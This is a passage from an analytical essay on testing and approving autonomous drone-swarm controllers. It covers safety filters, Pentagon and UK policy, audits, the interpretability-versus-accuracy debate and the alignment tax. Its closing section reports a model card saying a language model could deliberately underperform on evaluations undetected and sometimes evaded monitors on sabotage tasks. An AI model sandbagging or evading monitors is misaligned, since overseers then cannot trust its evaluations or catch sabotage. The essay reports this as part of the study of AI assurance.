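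Deadlock probably also explains why fewer agents reached their goals with the learned barrier as the space filled up, although the paper claims that its method doesn't sacrifice goal-reaching for safety. A searching swarm may be less affected, since its drones seldom have to reach one particular point. A shared convention such as yielding to the right, which the quadruped robots learned in training, would also prevent the two-drone deadlock.

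Limits can also conflict. If every drone cooperates and no gap is already too small, hovering satisfies every spacing limit in the velocity-based version, so the filter always has at least one safe command. An intruder can leave it with none. Suppose one of C's drones is hovering at the side of the box, and an enemy drone five metres away on the inner side is flying at it at ten metres a second. The spacing limit requires C's drone to retreat outwards at ten metres a second, but the box limit forbids any outward movement, so no command satisfies both.

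Momentum can have the same effect without an enemy. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the optimisation may have no solution when safety limits conflict with motor limits, and they work out exactly where a solution exists for linear systems. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) leaves guaranteed solutions in crowded situations to future work. Until such guarantees exist, designers have to rank the limits beforehand, and ASTM requires a component that chooses between monitors when they disagree. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore cross a boundary on the map to avoid hitting the ground. A's designers face the same choice between Avoid and Turn back.

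A filter also depends on accurate measurements and an accurate model. If each drone's reported position can be off by three metres, the measured gap between two drones can be off by six, so the designers must raise the minimum distance in h from five metres to eleven. Suppose instead that h is the distance to the side of the box, with α = 1, and that the model omits an outward wind of five metres a second. If the network keeps pushing outwards, the drone comes to rest five metres outside the box, where the filter commands enough inward speed to hold it against the wind.

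Lost radio messages can slow the search. A neighbour last heard from two seconds ago could be 20 metres from its reported position. If the filter assumes the worst and keeps the drone 20 metres further away, an enemy who jams the radio can almost halt the search. Decoys could do the same, just as they could keep A's drones in Avoid.

### Controller C's score

In the earlier comparison, a flight that breaks the limit loses 50 points, and A's guaranteed score was 0.70. Suppose that C succeeds on 85% of flights, somewhat fewer than the unmonitored network, and that its monitor keeps the violation rate to 0.001. C then scores 0.85 − 50 × 0.001 = 0.80, and it would match A only if monitoring cut its success rate to 75%. An unmonitored B needs a violation rate of 0.002 or less to equal C. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 1,497 flights without a violation, and the testers have to repeat them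 whenever they retrain the network. For C they would mainly have to measure the success rate again, and 100 flights are enough to estimate a rate of 85% to within about seven percentage points.

The monitor's own 0.001 still needs evidence. To collect it, testers can replace the network with a program that deliberately and repeatedly flies at the side of the box. If each of thirty drones does so every 20 seconds, a twenty-minute flight contains 1,800 attempts to break the limit. These attempts are far from independent because they share the same weather and software. The testers would therefore have to repeat them in different winds and with failing sensors, but this is still much quicker than waiting for B to make a mistake by chance.

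C scores 0.80 only if the monitor's assumptions hold. The monitor might fail in a way that doesn't affect A, perhaps because its computer falls behind when many drones crowd together. If that happens in one flight in a hundred, and a drone leaves the box in a fifth of those flights, C's violation rate rises to about 0.003 and its score falls to 0.70, level with A. Failures that affect both controllers, such as a jammed satellite signal, don't count against C in this comparison. The engineers could put the monitor on A too. That would replace some of the evidence they now need about A's rules, but it wouldn't help A find more vehicles.

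### Limits that no formula can express

The box and the five-metre gap suit a monitor because sensors can measure the distances, physics predicts how a command will change them, and a drone can nearly always stop. The backup for "engage only lawful targets" is also simple, because the weapon can stay on its rack, but the monitor would need a number that is positive when the target is lawful and negative when it isn't. Whether a person is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender depends on recognising what the camera shows and judging the situation around it. A soldier can surrender without changing his position or uniform, so measuring those would not be enough.

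The ASTM practice allows its monitor to use only checked data, and the label from a camera network is unchecked. The input manager can reject a label that flickers or a vehicle that appears to move at 500 kilometres an hour, but it can't establish that a steady, plausible label is correct. A second image classifier could act as the monitor, but the two would probably mislabel many of the same images, as the independently written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs.

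Designers can write software limits that block a weapon release outside a defined area, within 200 metres of a listed hospital, after two weapons have been released, or without an operator's approval in the last thirty seconds. Each limit narrows what a faulty network can do, and reviewers could check it thoroughly. None of them tests whether a lorry inside the permitted area is carrying ammunition or refugees. Controller A needs the same limits and has the same gap, since its readable rules act on the same camera's output.

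## How weapons are tested and approved in practice

Armed forces have to decide which weapons to field even though nobody can write a monitor that recognises a lawful target. The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has chosen.

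The swarm in the invented mission changes category as its load and orders change.

| Version of the swarm | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Carries only cameras | Outside the directive | No |
| Attacks a particular group of vehicles that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Finds vehicles of a certain model and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, with an operator able to stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

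The exemption in the last row covers only attacks on equipment in defence against sudden or overwhelming attacks. In the third row, ordering a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model doesn't count as choosing a specific group, so the weapon is autonomous.

These categories don't depend on the type of software. A missile with an unreadable neural network doesn't need the senior review if an operator chose its target, while Controller A, the readable state machine, would need it if its drones chose their own targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means, and wants the Pentagon to update its definitions rather than rewrite them from scratch.

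### Testing under Directive 3000.09

Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through verification and realistic testing. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the damage they do. A weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator. For a swarm, this requirement is close to the claim that it will stay within its assigned limits. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour.

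The directive sets no number for "sufficient", but it makes the Pentagon's research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still achieving the mission, not avoiding all risk by never attacking. The policy therefore reflects part of the argument for controller B, the neural network, which is that a weapon too cautious to work also has a drawback.

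The directive does not require a controller whose decision rules a person can read. The closest passage requires appropriate technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can see into, audit and explain, to a degree that depends on how much harm an unintended attack could do. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles, which the directive repeats, requires an appropriate understanding of how the system was developed, with auditable data sources and design documents. B's designers could meet much of this with records of its training, its simulator and every version of its weights. The text would also allow a strict reviewer to decide that "appropriate" means readable rules for an armed swarm over a town.

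However, some testing rules fit a state machine more easily than a network. After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must look for new "operating states" in any changed software, and a change to the "state transition matrix" may mean testing the whole system again. Controller A's table of six states and the switches between them is almost such a matrix already. For B, engineers would have to invent the states, perhaps by sorting its flights into searching, circling and swerving, and those categories might not capture every change.

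Retraining raises a harder problem. Before fielding a weapon that needs the senior review, developers must show that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon needs a fresh review if the new algorithms differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, but the directive doesn't specify whether new weights in the same network differ that much. If every retraining required a review, an enemy who found a new exploit every month could keep B under review permanently, but without any such reviews, B could eventually become a different controller from the one officials approved. Controller C, the network with a checked monitor, avoids part of this difficulty because the evidence about the box concerns the monitor rather than the retrained network.

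### Who gives approval

If an autonomous weapon needs the senior review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. They check that the design allows commanders to exercise judgment over the use of force and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials examine test results, operator training and a plan for monitoring the weapon in service.

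The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the separate section on testing, so a weapon that skips the review would still have to go through realistic tests.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, armed or not, so it would apply to a swarm that carries only cameras. Defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Under British policy, the relevant people should also have an appropriate understanding of an AI system and its outputs, and designers should build systems in a way that makes this understanding possible. The word "appropriate" leaves as much room for judgment as it does in the American text, and neither policy rules out a network that nobody can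 interpret.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

In its September 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense acknowledges that it can be impossible to directly evaluate a learned component's internal workings. The patterns a model uses depend on its training data as well as its code, and data that represent combat against a foreign enemy are hard to get. Testers may also have no physical model that predicts what the component will do, so they have to test the whole system comprehensively.

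The Department estimates that comprehensive testing could easily involve billions or trillions of possible conditions, counting weather, terrain, background clutter, friendly forces and the enemy's actions. Twelve factors with six settings each make about 2.2 billion combinations, and trying each once at twenty flights a day would take roughly 300,000 years.

The Department lists ten remedies for black-box components, and replacing the components with readable software isn't one of them. The table shows seven methods from the guidebook, some of which the Department recommends for other problems.

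| Method | What it involves | Among the ten for black boxes? |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance cases | Arguing from evidence to a safety claim | Yes |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Recording a system's internal state and decisions | Yes |
| Runtime assurance | Overriding the system near a safety limit | Yes |
| Post-acceptance testing | Continuing to test after fielding | Yes |
| Code isolation | Separating critical software from the rest | No |
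| Formal verification | Proving that a design has a property | No |
| Task-based certification | Approving one task at a time | No |

Cognitive instrumentation is meant to show whether a fault came from the code, the algorithm, the training data or a sensor. With controller A, a drone needs to log only its state and the reading that caused each switch. If B's drones logged all 128 hidden units ten times a second, one twenty-minute flight by thirty drones would produce about 46 million numbers, none with a readable name such as "Avoid". The Department warns of data overload, concedes that testers may still need separate tools to explain AI components, and says that resources for cognitive instrumentation are lacking.

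In code isolation, developers keep safety-critical software separate from other software and build the two on different development platforms. Testers then check changes to the critical part thoroughly and changes to the rest more lightly. Controller C suits this arrangement because its monitor can go in the critical part and its network can change often. But the division works only if the network isn't safety-critical. If the network decides which vehicle to attack, its mistakes can kill people, so light testing isn't defensible.

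The guidebook warns that formal verification is costly, scales poorly and requires modelling the physical world, which is difficult. These warnings are fair for whole swarms flying in real wind. But leaving formal verification off the black-box list is probably too cautious for networks as small as B, since verification tools have proved or disproved many properties of networks of similar size.

Task-based certification limits a system's licence by task as well as by conditions. The Pentagon could certify B to search an empty range, then to search over troops, and withhold permission to attack anything until it had much stronger evidence. The Pentagon acknowledges that judging complex decisions this way can be subjective. The approach also assumes that the system will go on improving, which may not be true of a cheap drone that a force uses once.

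The Department accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, because many of the most serious failures are very rare. It wants testers to keep collecting data after a system is accepted and in service, with teams that deliberately attack its weaknesses. This is reasonable, because it takes a great many failure-free flights to show that a failure is rare, but someone has to be there to collect the data and act on them.

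Newer rules for writing software do depend on people reading it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that treats AI-generated code as unverified and requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. A person could usefully review a new threshold in A, but not new weights in B.

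### What auditors found

In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's testing policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases partly included these practices, but those for the two purchasing routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven.

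GAO found that testing, which officials often blame for delays, more often exposes problems that were there from the start, because programmes begin with optimistic assumptions about how a weapon will perform. The 79 major programmes GAO had examined in June 2025 expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Cutting tests would save some of that time, but it wouldn't make the weapons perform as assumed.

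The guidebook has less force than a policy because, as GAO notes, test guidance is generally optional. The Pentagon has also reduced independent oversight. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing across the armed forces, to drop functions that the law doesn't require and to cut civilian staff. This left it with 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its former strength. A November 2025 memorandum called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The Army, Navy and Air Force do have their own test organisations, but these belong to the services that want the weapons. Weapons under Directive 3000.09 still need the same tests, but fewer independent staff are available to check them.

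KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* carries NPR's account of a second GAO report, published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed officials from ten of more than 300 AI projects about six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon had issued in 2021. Most had taken at least first steps to follow them. But four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

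Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are. Even if GAO had picked them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share between about 7% and 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage. The staffing figure doesn't depend on the survey. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled three posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but hadn't done so by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction.

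### Failures at sea

The US Navy's trials of drone boats off California in 2025 show that serious failures can have causes other than an unreadable neural network. Reuters reported that one boat stalled in a July test and that, while officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it, rode over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the sea. Reuters attributed the incidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

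The Wall Street Journal described a related failure in a May test, when more than a dozen boats rejected their commands and stopped. This was their fail-safe, but it made them obstacles for other vessels. Controller C's backup, which brakes and hovers, could cause the same problem in a crowded sky.

Readable decision rules would not have prevented a breakdown between two companies' software, though readable logs might have made it easier to find. Defenders of rapid trials also have a good argument that collisions should happen on test ranges, because a team that finds such a fault in July can fix it before a war. The argument is weaker when people are aboard nearby boats, and it assumes that the Navy will delay fielding until the fix works.

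### The dispute over speed

Hegseth has argued since January that the Pentagon is too slow. A memo that month called for an "AI-first" force, and in a speech at SpaceX he complained of committees that take months or years. He considered falling behind a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do exactly what its users intend. When he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he said war was changing faster than the process supporting it, according to The Straits Times (*Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The newspaper also reports estimates that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine.

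His strongest argument is that delay also kills, because soldiers without a working drone may have to do its job themselves. Long tests can also go out of date, because an enemy may change its jamming before a trial ends.

A memorandum meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to an official release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must give written reasons for any refusal, and a request that waits more than 30 days goes to the secretary's office. Legal reviews should generally take ten days. The services won't repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently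 unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had reissued guidance on approving these weapons.

Much of this is sensible. Reusing valid test data saves time, and granting interim approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable resembles the graded licences that test specialists recommend. The difficulty is deciding whether a change is material, which is much easier for a new threshold in A than for new weights in B.

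### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. The deadline passed by mid-September at the latest. By early December the Pentagon had apparently published no new text, so the 2023 version remains the public policy.

The memorandum requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliable means performing as required under given conditions, and robust means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for. Steerable means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards a set of objectives, and controllable means that they can monitor it and take corrective action. A neural network could meet all four definitions even if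 no one could read its rules. The list has no equivalent of the 2023 directive's wording about transparent and explainable technology, but the memorandum does not require the Pentagon to remove that wording.

Robustness outside the intended conditions may be the hardest of the four to show with test flights. The memorandum also requires standard methods for testing and verifying AI within 120 days, and a plan for a national AI test range if Congress provides the money. Better shared methods could help with both inspectable and opaque controllers.

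Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace. He wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies after a "compressed" rewrite, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The strongest reason for this worry is the risk to friendly troops. A drone that mistakes friendly vehicles for hostile ones kills the soldiers it is supposed to protect, and units that have seen this happen may stop using it. The engineers behind the F-16's automatic pull-up similarly feared that pilots would switch off a system they didn't trust.

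Some members of Congress want to put part of the policy into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. It would also require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, without defining the phrase. Once enacted, these requirements could be changed only by Congress, whereas a secretary can rewrite a directive in 90 days. They would give outsiders more evidence about failures but would not require controllers to be inspectable.

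### Combat as a test

Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created on 30 September, is meant to lead to the new command by October 2027. Its office, led by Owen West and Max Strasiser, will try out a purchasing process that connects operators with manufacturers and emphasizes rapid testing and fielding, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). West and Strasiser's October letter, quoted earlier, lists combat performance among the reasons to expand or cut a system.

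Combat testing measures effectiveness without a reality gap and against the enemy's actual jamming and decoys. It also exposes weaknesses that a manufacturer might prefer not to look for.

Competitions are a poor way to detect rare failures. The second Drone Dominance competition averaged about 81 sorties per drone type. Completing 81 sorties without a serious failure rules out only failure rates above about 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

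Suppose A and B entered a competition of that size with the success rates from the earlier comparison, 75% and 90%. Suppose also that A leaves the box on one flight in a thousand and B on four in a thousand, the rates that made their scores equal in that comparison. B would complete more successful searches than A about 99 times in 100. In two competitions out of three, neither controller would leave the box, so the judges would usually see that B succeeds more often but not that it leaves the box more often.

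More combat eventually corrects this. In 10,000 sorties each, A would be expected to leave the box ten times and B forty times, a difference that would be hard to miss if somebody recorded it. By then, though, the violations would have happened near real people. Strikes on the wrong target are harder to count than stray drones, since a unit in combat may never learn who was in a burning lorry. The US Supreme Court preferred controlled tests of drug-detection dogs to field records for much the same reason. A sound version of Agincourt's approach would use combat results to compare effectiveness and separate, deliberately difficult trials to measure safety.

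### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute over who decides when an AI system is reliable enough became public in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (2026).

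Anthropic's argument was about reliability, not readable rules. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced models were not reliable enough to control them. He said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability. The company that trained a model probably knows many of its weaknesses, and if the buyer has halved its independent test office, the maker's refusal is one of the remaining checks.

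The Pentagon replied that it didn't want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, or for mass surveillance, which it called illegal. It wanted permission for every lawful use, and said no company could dictate how it made operational decisions. Its best argument is that commanders answer to elected leaders and military law, while a company's executives answer to neither for the conduct of a war. If a supplier can withdraw a system during a battle, that is also a possible cause of failure, and testers would have to count it against the system.

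NSPM-11 later adopted this position. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows temporary exceptions.

The clause helps assurance because, if a supplier could retrain B without telling anyone, testers might not know that their flight records no longer applied. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault after delivery could stop the system's use only by persuading the government. The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the government still has enough independent testers to judge the warning.

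## Parallels with interpretability and the alignment tax

Whether a government should insist on readable software depends partly on how much performance it would lose by doing so. Statisticians have argued about that loss since at least 2001, and AI safety researchers discuss a similar one, which they call the alignment tax.

### Breiman's case for accuracy first

Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, thought his colleagues relied too much on simple formulas that they could explain but that often fitted the world badly. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), he compared single decision trees, which a person can read, with random forests, in which 50 or 100 randomly varied trees vote on each answer. The table shows the percentage of test cases each method got wrong on five of his ten data sets.

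| Task | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Types of glass | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |

Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction, because it is very hard to trace how a hundred trees voted their way to a result. He called this conflict between accuracy and interpretability the Occam dilemma, and advised researchers to get accuracy first, then try to understand where it comes from.

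He also doubted that reading a simple model is the best way to learn from data. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, identified two of 19 factors as the most important for the survival of 155 hepatitis patients. When the regression used only those two, its error rate rose from 17.4% to 22.9%, so the readable weights were a poor guide to which factors mattered. Supporters of controller B, the neural network, can similarly argue that engineers may learn more by changing B's inputs and watching its output than by reading a clear but misleading rule.

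### Rudin's reply

In the best-known reply, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She finds that they often don't when the data are structured, meaning made up of naturally meaningful quantities such as a person's age.

One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on records from one Florida county. In another project, to predict failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions far more than changing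 the algorithm did.

Rudin explains such results with Breiman's own observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses tell different stories about one event. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Rudin argues that a large set of good models probably includes a readable one. Complicated functions usually have simpler ones close to them, and if every model near a good one is also good, the simpler one will be good too.

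Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, adds that this happens when outcomes are noisy, meaning that the same inputs can lead to different results. Part of the reason is that noise narrows the gap in accuracy between models. Suppose a complicated model has found the true rule for a yes-or-no outcome, and a simple model disagrees with it in 5% of cases. If outcomes always follow the rule, the complicated model makes no errors and the simple one is wrong 5% of the time. If chance reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complicated model is wrong 30% of the time and the simple one 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 32% of the time. The gap falls from five points to two, which a test with 500 cases could easily miss.

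Rudin accepts that complicated networks do better where there is little noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, for example, and neural networks dominate image and language tasks. Breiman's results fit this account fairly well, since the gap between single trees and forests is smallest for diabetes and largest for letters and digits, where the right answer is rarely in doubt. Rudin also objects that Breiman's trees came from CART, which never optimises the tree as a whole. Modern algorithms can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes.

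By her argument, a good readable model probably exists, but finding it can still be computationally hard. She reports that she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model, although her experience is mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance.

### Whether her argument covers controllers

Most of a drone's inputs are structured in Rudin's sense, since they are distances, speeds and a battery level. Search results are also noisy, because they depend on the wind and on where the vehicles happen to be, so many search patterns probably score about the same. The effect of a motor command is much more predictable, and whether a photograph shows a lorry does not depend on chance. Her argument therefore supports readable rules for choosing between behaviours such as Sweep and Inspect, but not for driving the motors or recognising vehicles. The decision-tree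 copies of networks described earlier showed a similar pattern, losing little performance on simple tasks and a lot on simulated runners with six motors.

However, Rudin's cases are single predictions, and a wrong forecast about one defendant doesn't alter the next defendant's record. A controller's poor decision can change the rest of the flight. Controllers are equally good only if they score equally well over whole flights, and two that differ only slightly in each decision may not.

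A drone's controller also has to suit the controllers of the other drones in its swarm. A swarm can work well if all its drones yield to the right or all yield to the left, but mixing the two makes collisions more likely. The good controllers may therefore fall into separate groups with bad ones in between. This doesn't rule out readable controllers, because "yield to the right" is a simple rule.

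The argument is weaker still when the swarm faces an enemy. Models in Rudin's set do about equally well on the same data, but an enemy can look for situations in which they differ. Two controllers that both find 80% of the vehicles in trials might perform very differently once the enemy uses decoys. So if a readable controller matches an opaque one in trials, that is weak evidence that it will do as well against an enemy, and any lead the opaque one has in trials may not last.

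Rudin also responds to the concern that people will game a model they can read. She argues that if a credit score really measures creditworthiness, anyone who raises their score has become a better borrower. This argument doesn't apply in war, because an enemy who learns that controller A's drones avoid anything within 15 metres gains only a way to distract them. But A's owners can read its rules without publishing them. An enemy who captures a drone may get the software of either controller, and can look for B's weaknesses by running it many times.

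Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate readable methods are on the same problem. The weaker rule would suit swarms. A company selling B would have to tune a state machine for the same mission and fly both, a comparison that swarm research mostly lacks.

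### From alignment tax to assurance tax

An aligned AI system is roughly one that does what its developers intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, defines the tax as what developers give up to ensure that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. They may spend more time or computing, or accept lower performance. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, both AI safety researchers.

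If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. If alignment removes all of the system's performance, people must choose between an unaligned system and none. Christiano describes two ways to handle the cases in between. Companies and governments can agree to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it by improving the methods that are easy to align. For swarms, an authority pays the tax when it refuses to approve B. Engineers reduce it when they find better ways to search for state machines or put a checked monitor around a network.

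The three taxes in Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* each have a counterpart for swarms.

| Kind of tax | For a language model | For an assurable swarm controller |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Lower scores after alignment training | Fewer vehicles found |
| Development | Researchers, computing, paid human feedback | Writing modules, building a monitor |
| Time to deployment | Months of further training and evaluation | Possibly negative, if it needs fewer test flights |

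Leike measures the performance tax as the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance. If a model has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. For swarms, we can count extra flights instead. In the invented comparison, B succeeded on 90% of flights, A on 75%, and controller C, the network with a monitor, on 85%. A force using A or C could repeat some searches to match B.

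| Controller | Extra flights if operators know which searches failed | Extra flights if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| A, the state machine | 20% | 80% |
| C, the monitored network | 6% | 39% |

With A, operators who know which searches failed would have to repeat four-fifths of the failures to reach 0.90, since 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.90. If they don't know, they have to repeat four-fifths of all searches. The calculation assumes that a second flight has the same chance of success as the first, so it doesn't apply if the vehicle has left by then.

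These figures compare averages. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that machine learning developed largely for low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting, and that even one error in a high-stakes decision may be too many. For swarms, the assurance tax is the performance a force loses by choosing the controller it can assure, and it can change sign when guaranteed levels are compared instead. After 300 clean flights in the invented comparison, B's guaranteed score was 0.40 and A's was 0.70, so choosing A gained 0.30. After 3,000, B's was 0.85, so choosing A lost 0.15. Anyone quoting an assurance tax should therefore state how much testing the opaque controller has had and how much confidence the authority requires.

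### The price of readable language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) measured a tax of this kind in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections for a person to follow.

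The researchers then set 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping performance above a fixed level. The remaining parts, called a circuit, were about one-sixteenth the size of the circuits in ordinary, dense models of comparable ability.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text. Another circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Engineers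 find faults in A's rules in a similar way. The result suggests that a readable model can help people find weaknesses in an opaque one, even if nobody deploys the readable model.

Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, an alignment tax of 9,900% to 99,900% on Leike's measure. Making a model sparser at a fixed total size made it easier to interpret but less capable. Making it larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both interpretability and capability. But Gao and colleagues had not found a way to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

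Even these sparse models are readable only in a limited sense. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. They thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace for someone who did not already know the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be interpreted individually, which was not true of dense models.

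The same increase in computation might be practical for a swarm. B needs about 6,000 multiplications per decision, so a thousandfold increase at ten decisions a second would require 60 million multiplications a second, a small fraction of what image-recognition software typically needs for video. Sparse training might not make B readable, though. Units in a language model often correspond to things that have names, such as a quotation mark, but a unit in B might respond to an unnamed blend of distance, closing speed and battery level.

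### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. People and monitoring software can read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of trouble. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

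OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside text that looks unrelated.

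OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. It behaved better in tests, but its reasoning was harder to check, so alignment can improve while assurance weakens. Retraining a swarm's network can have the same effect if its score rises but its old flight record no longer applies.

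OpenAI now monitors all the work Astra does with tools for outside users, which it says takes significant computing power. This resembles the monitor around controller C, because the company spends that computing power on a check outside the model. The overview is evidence that a leading developer can release a model that is harder to monitor than the last one. It doesn't measure the alignment tax, because it doesn't estimate how capable a more readable Astra would have been.

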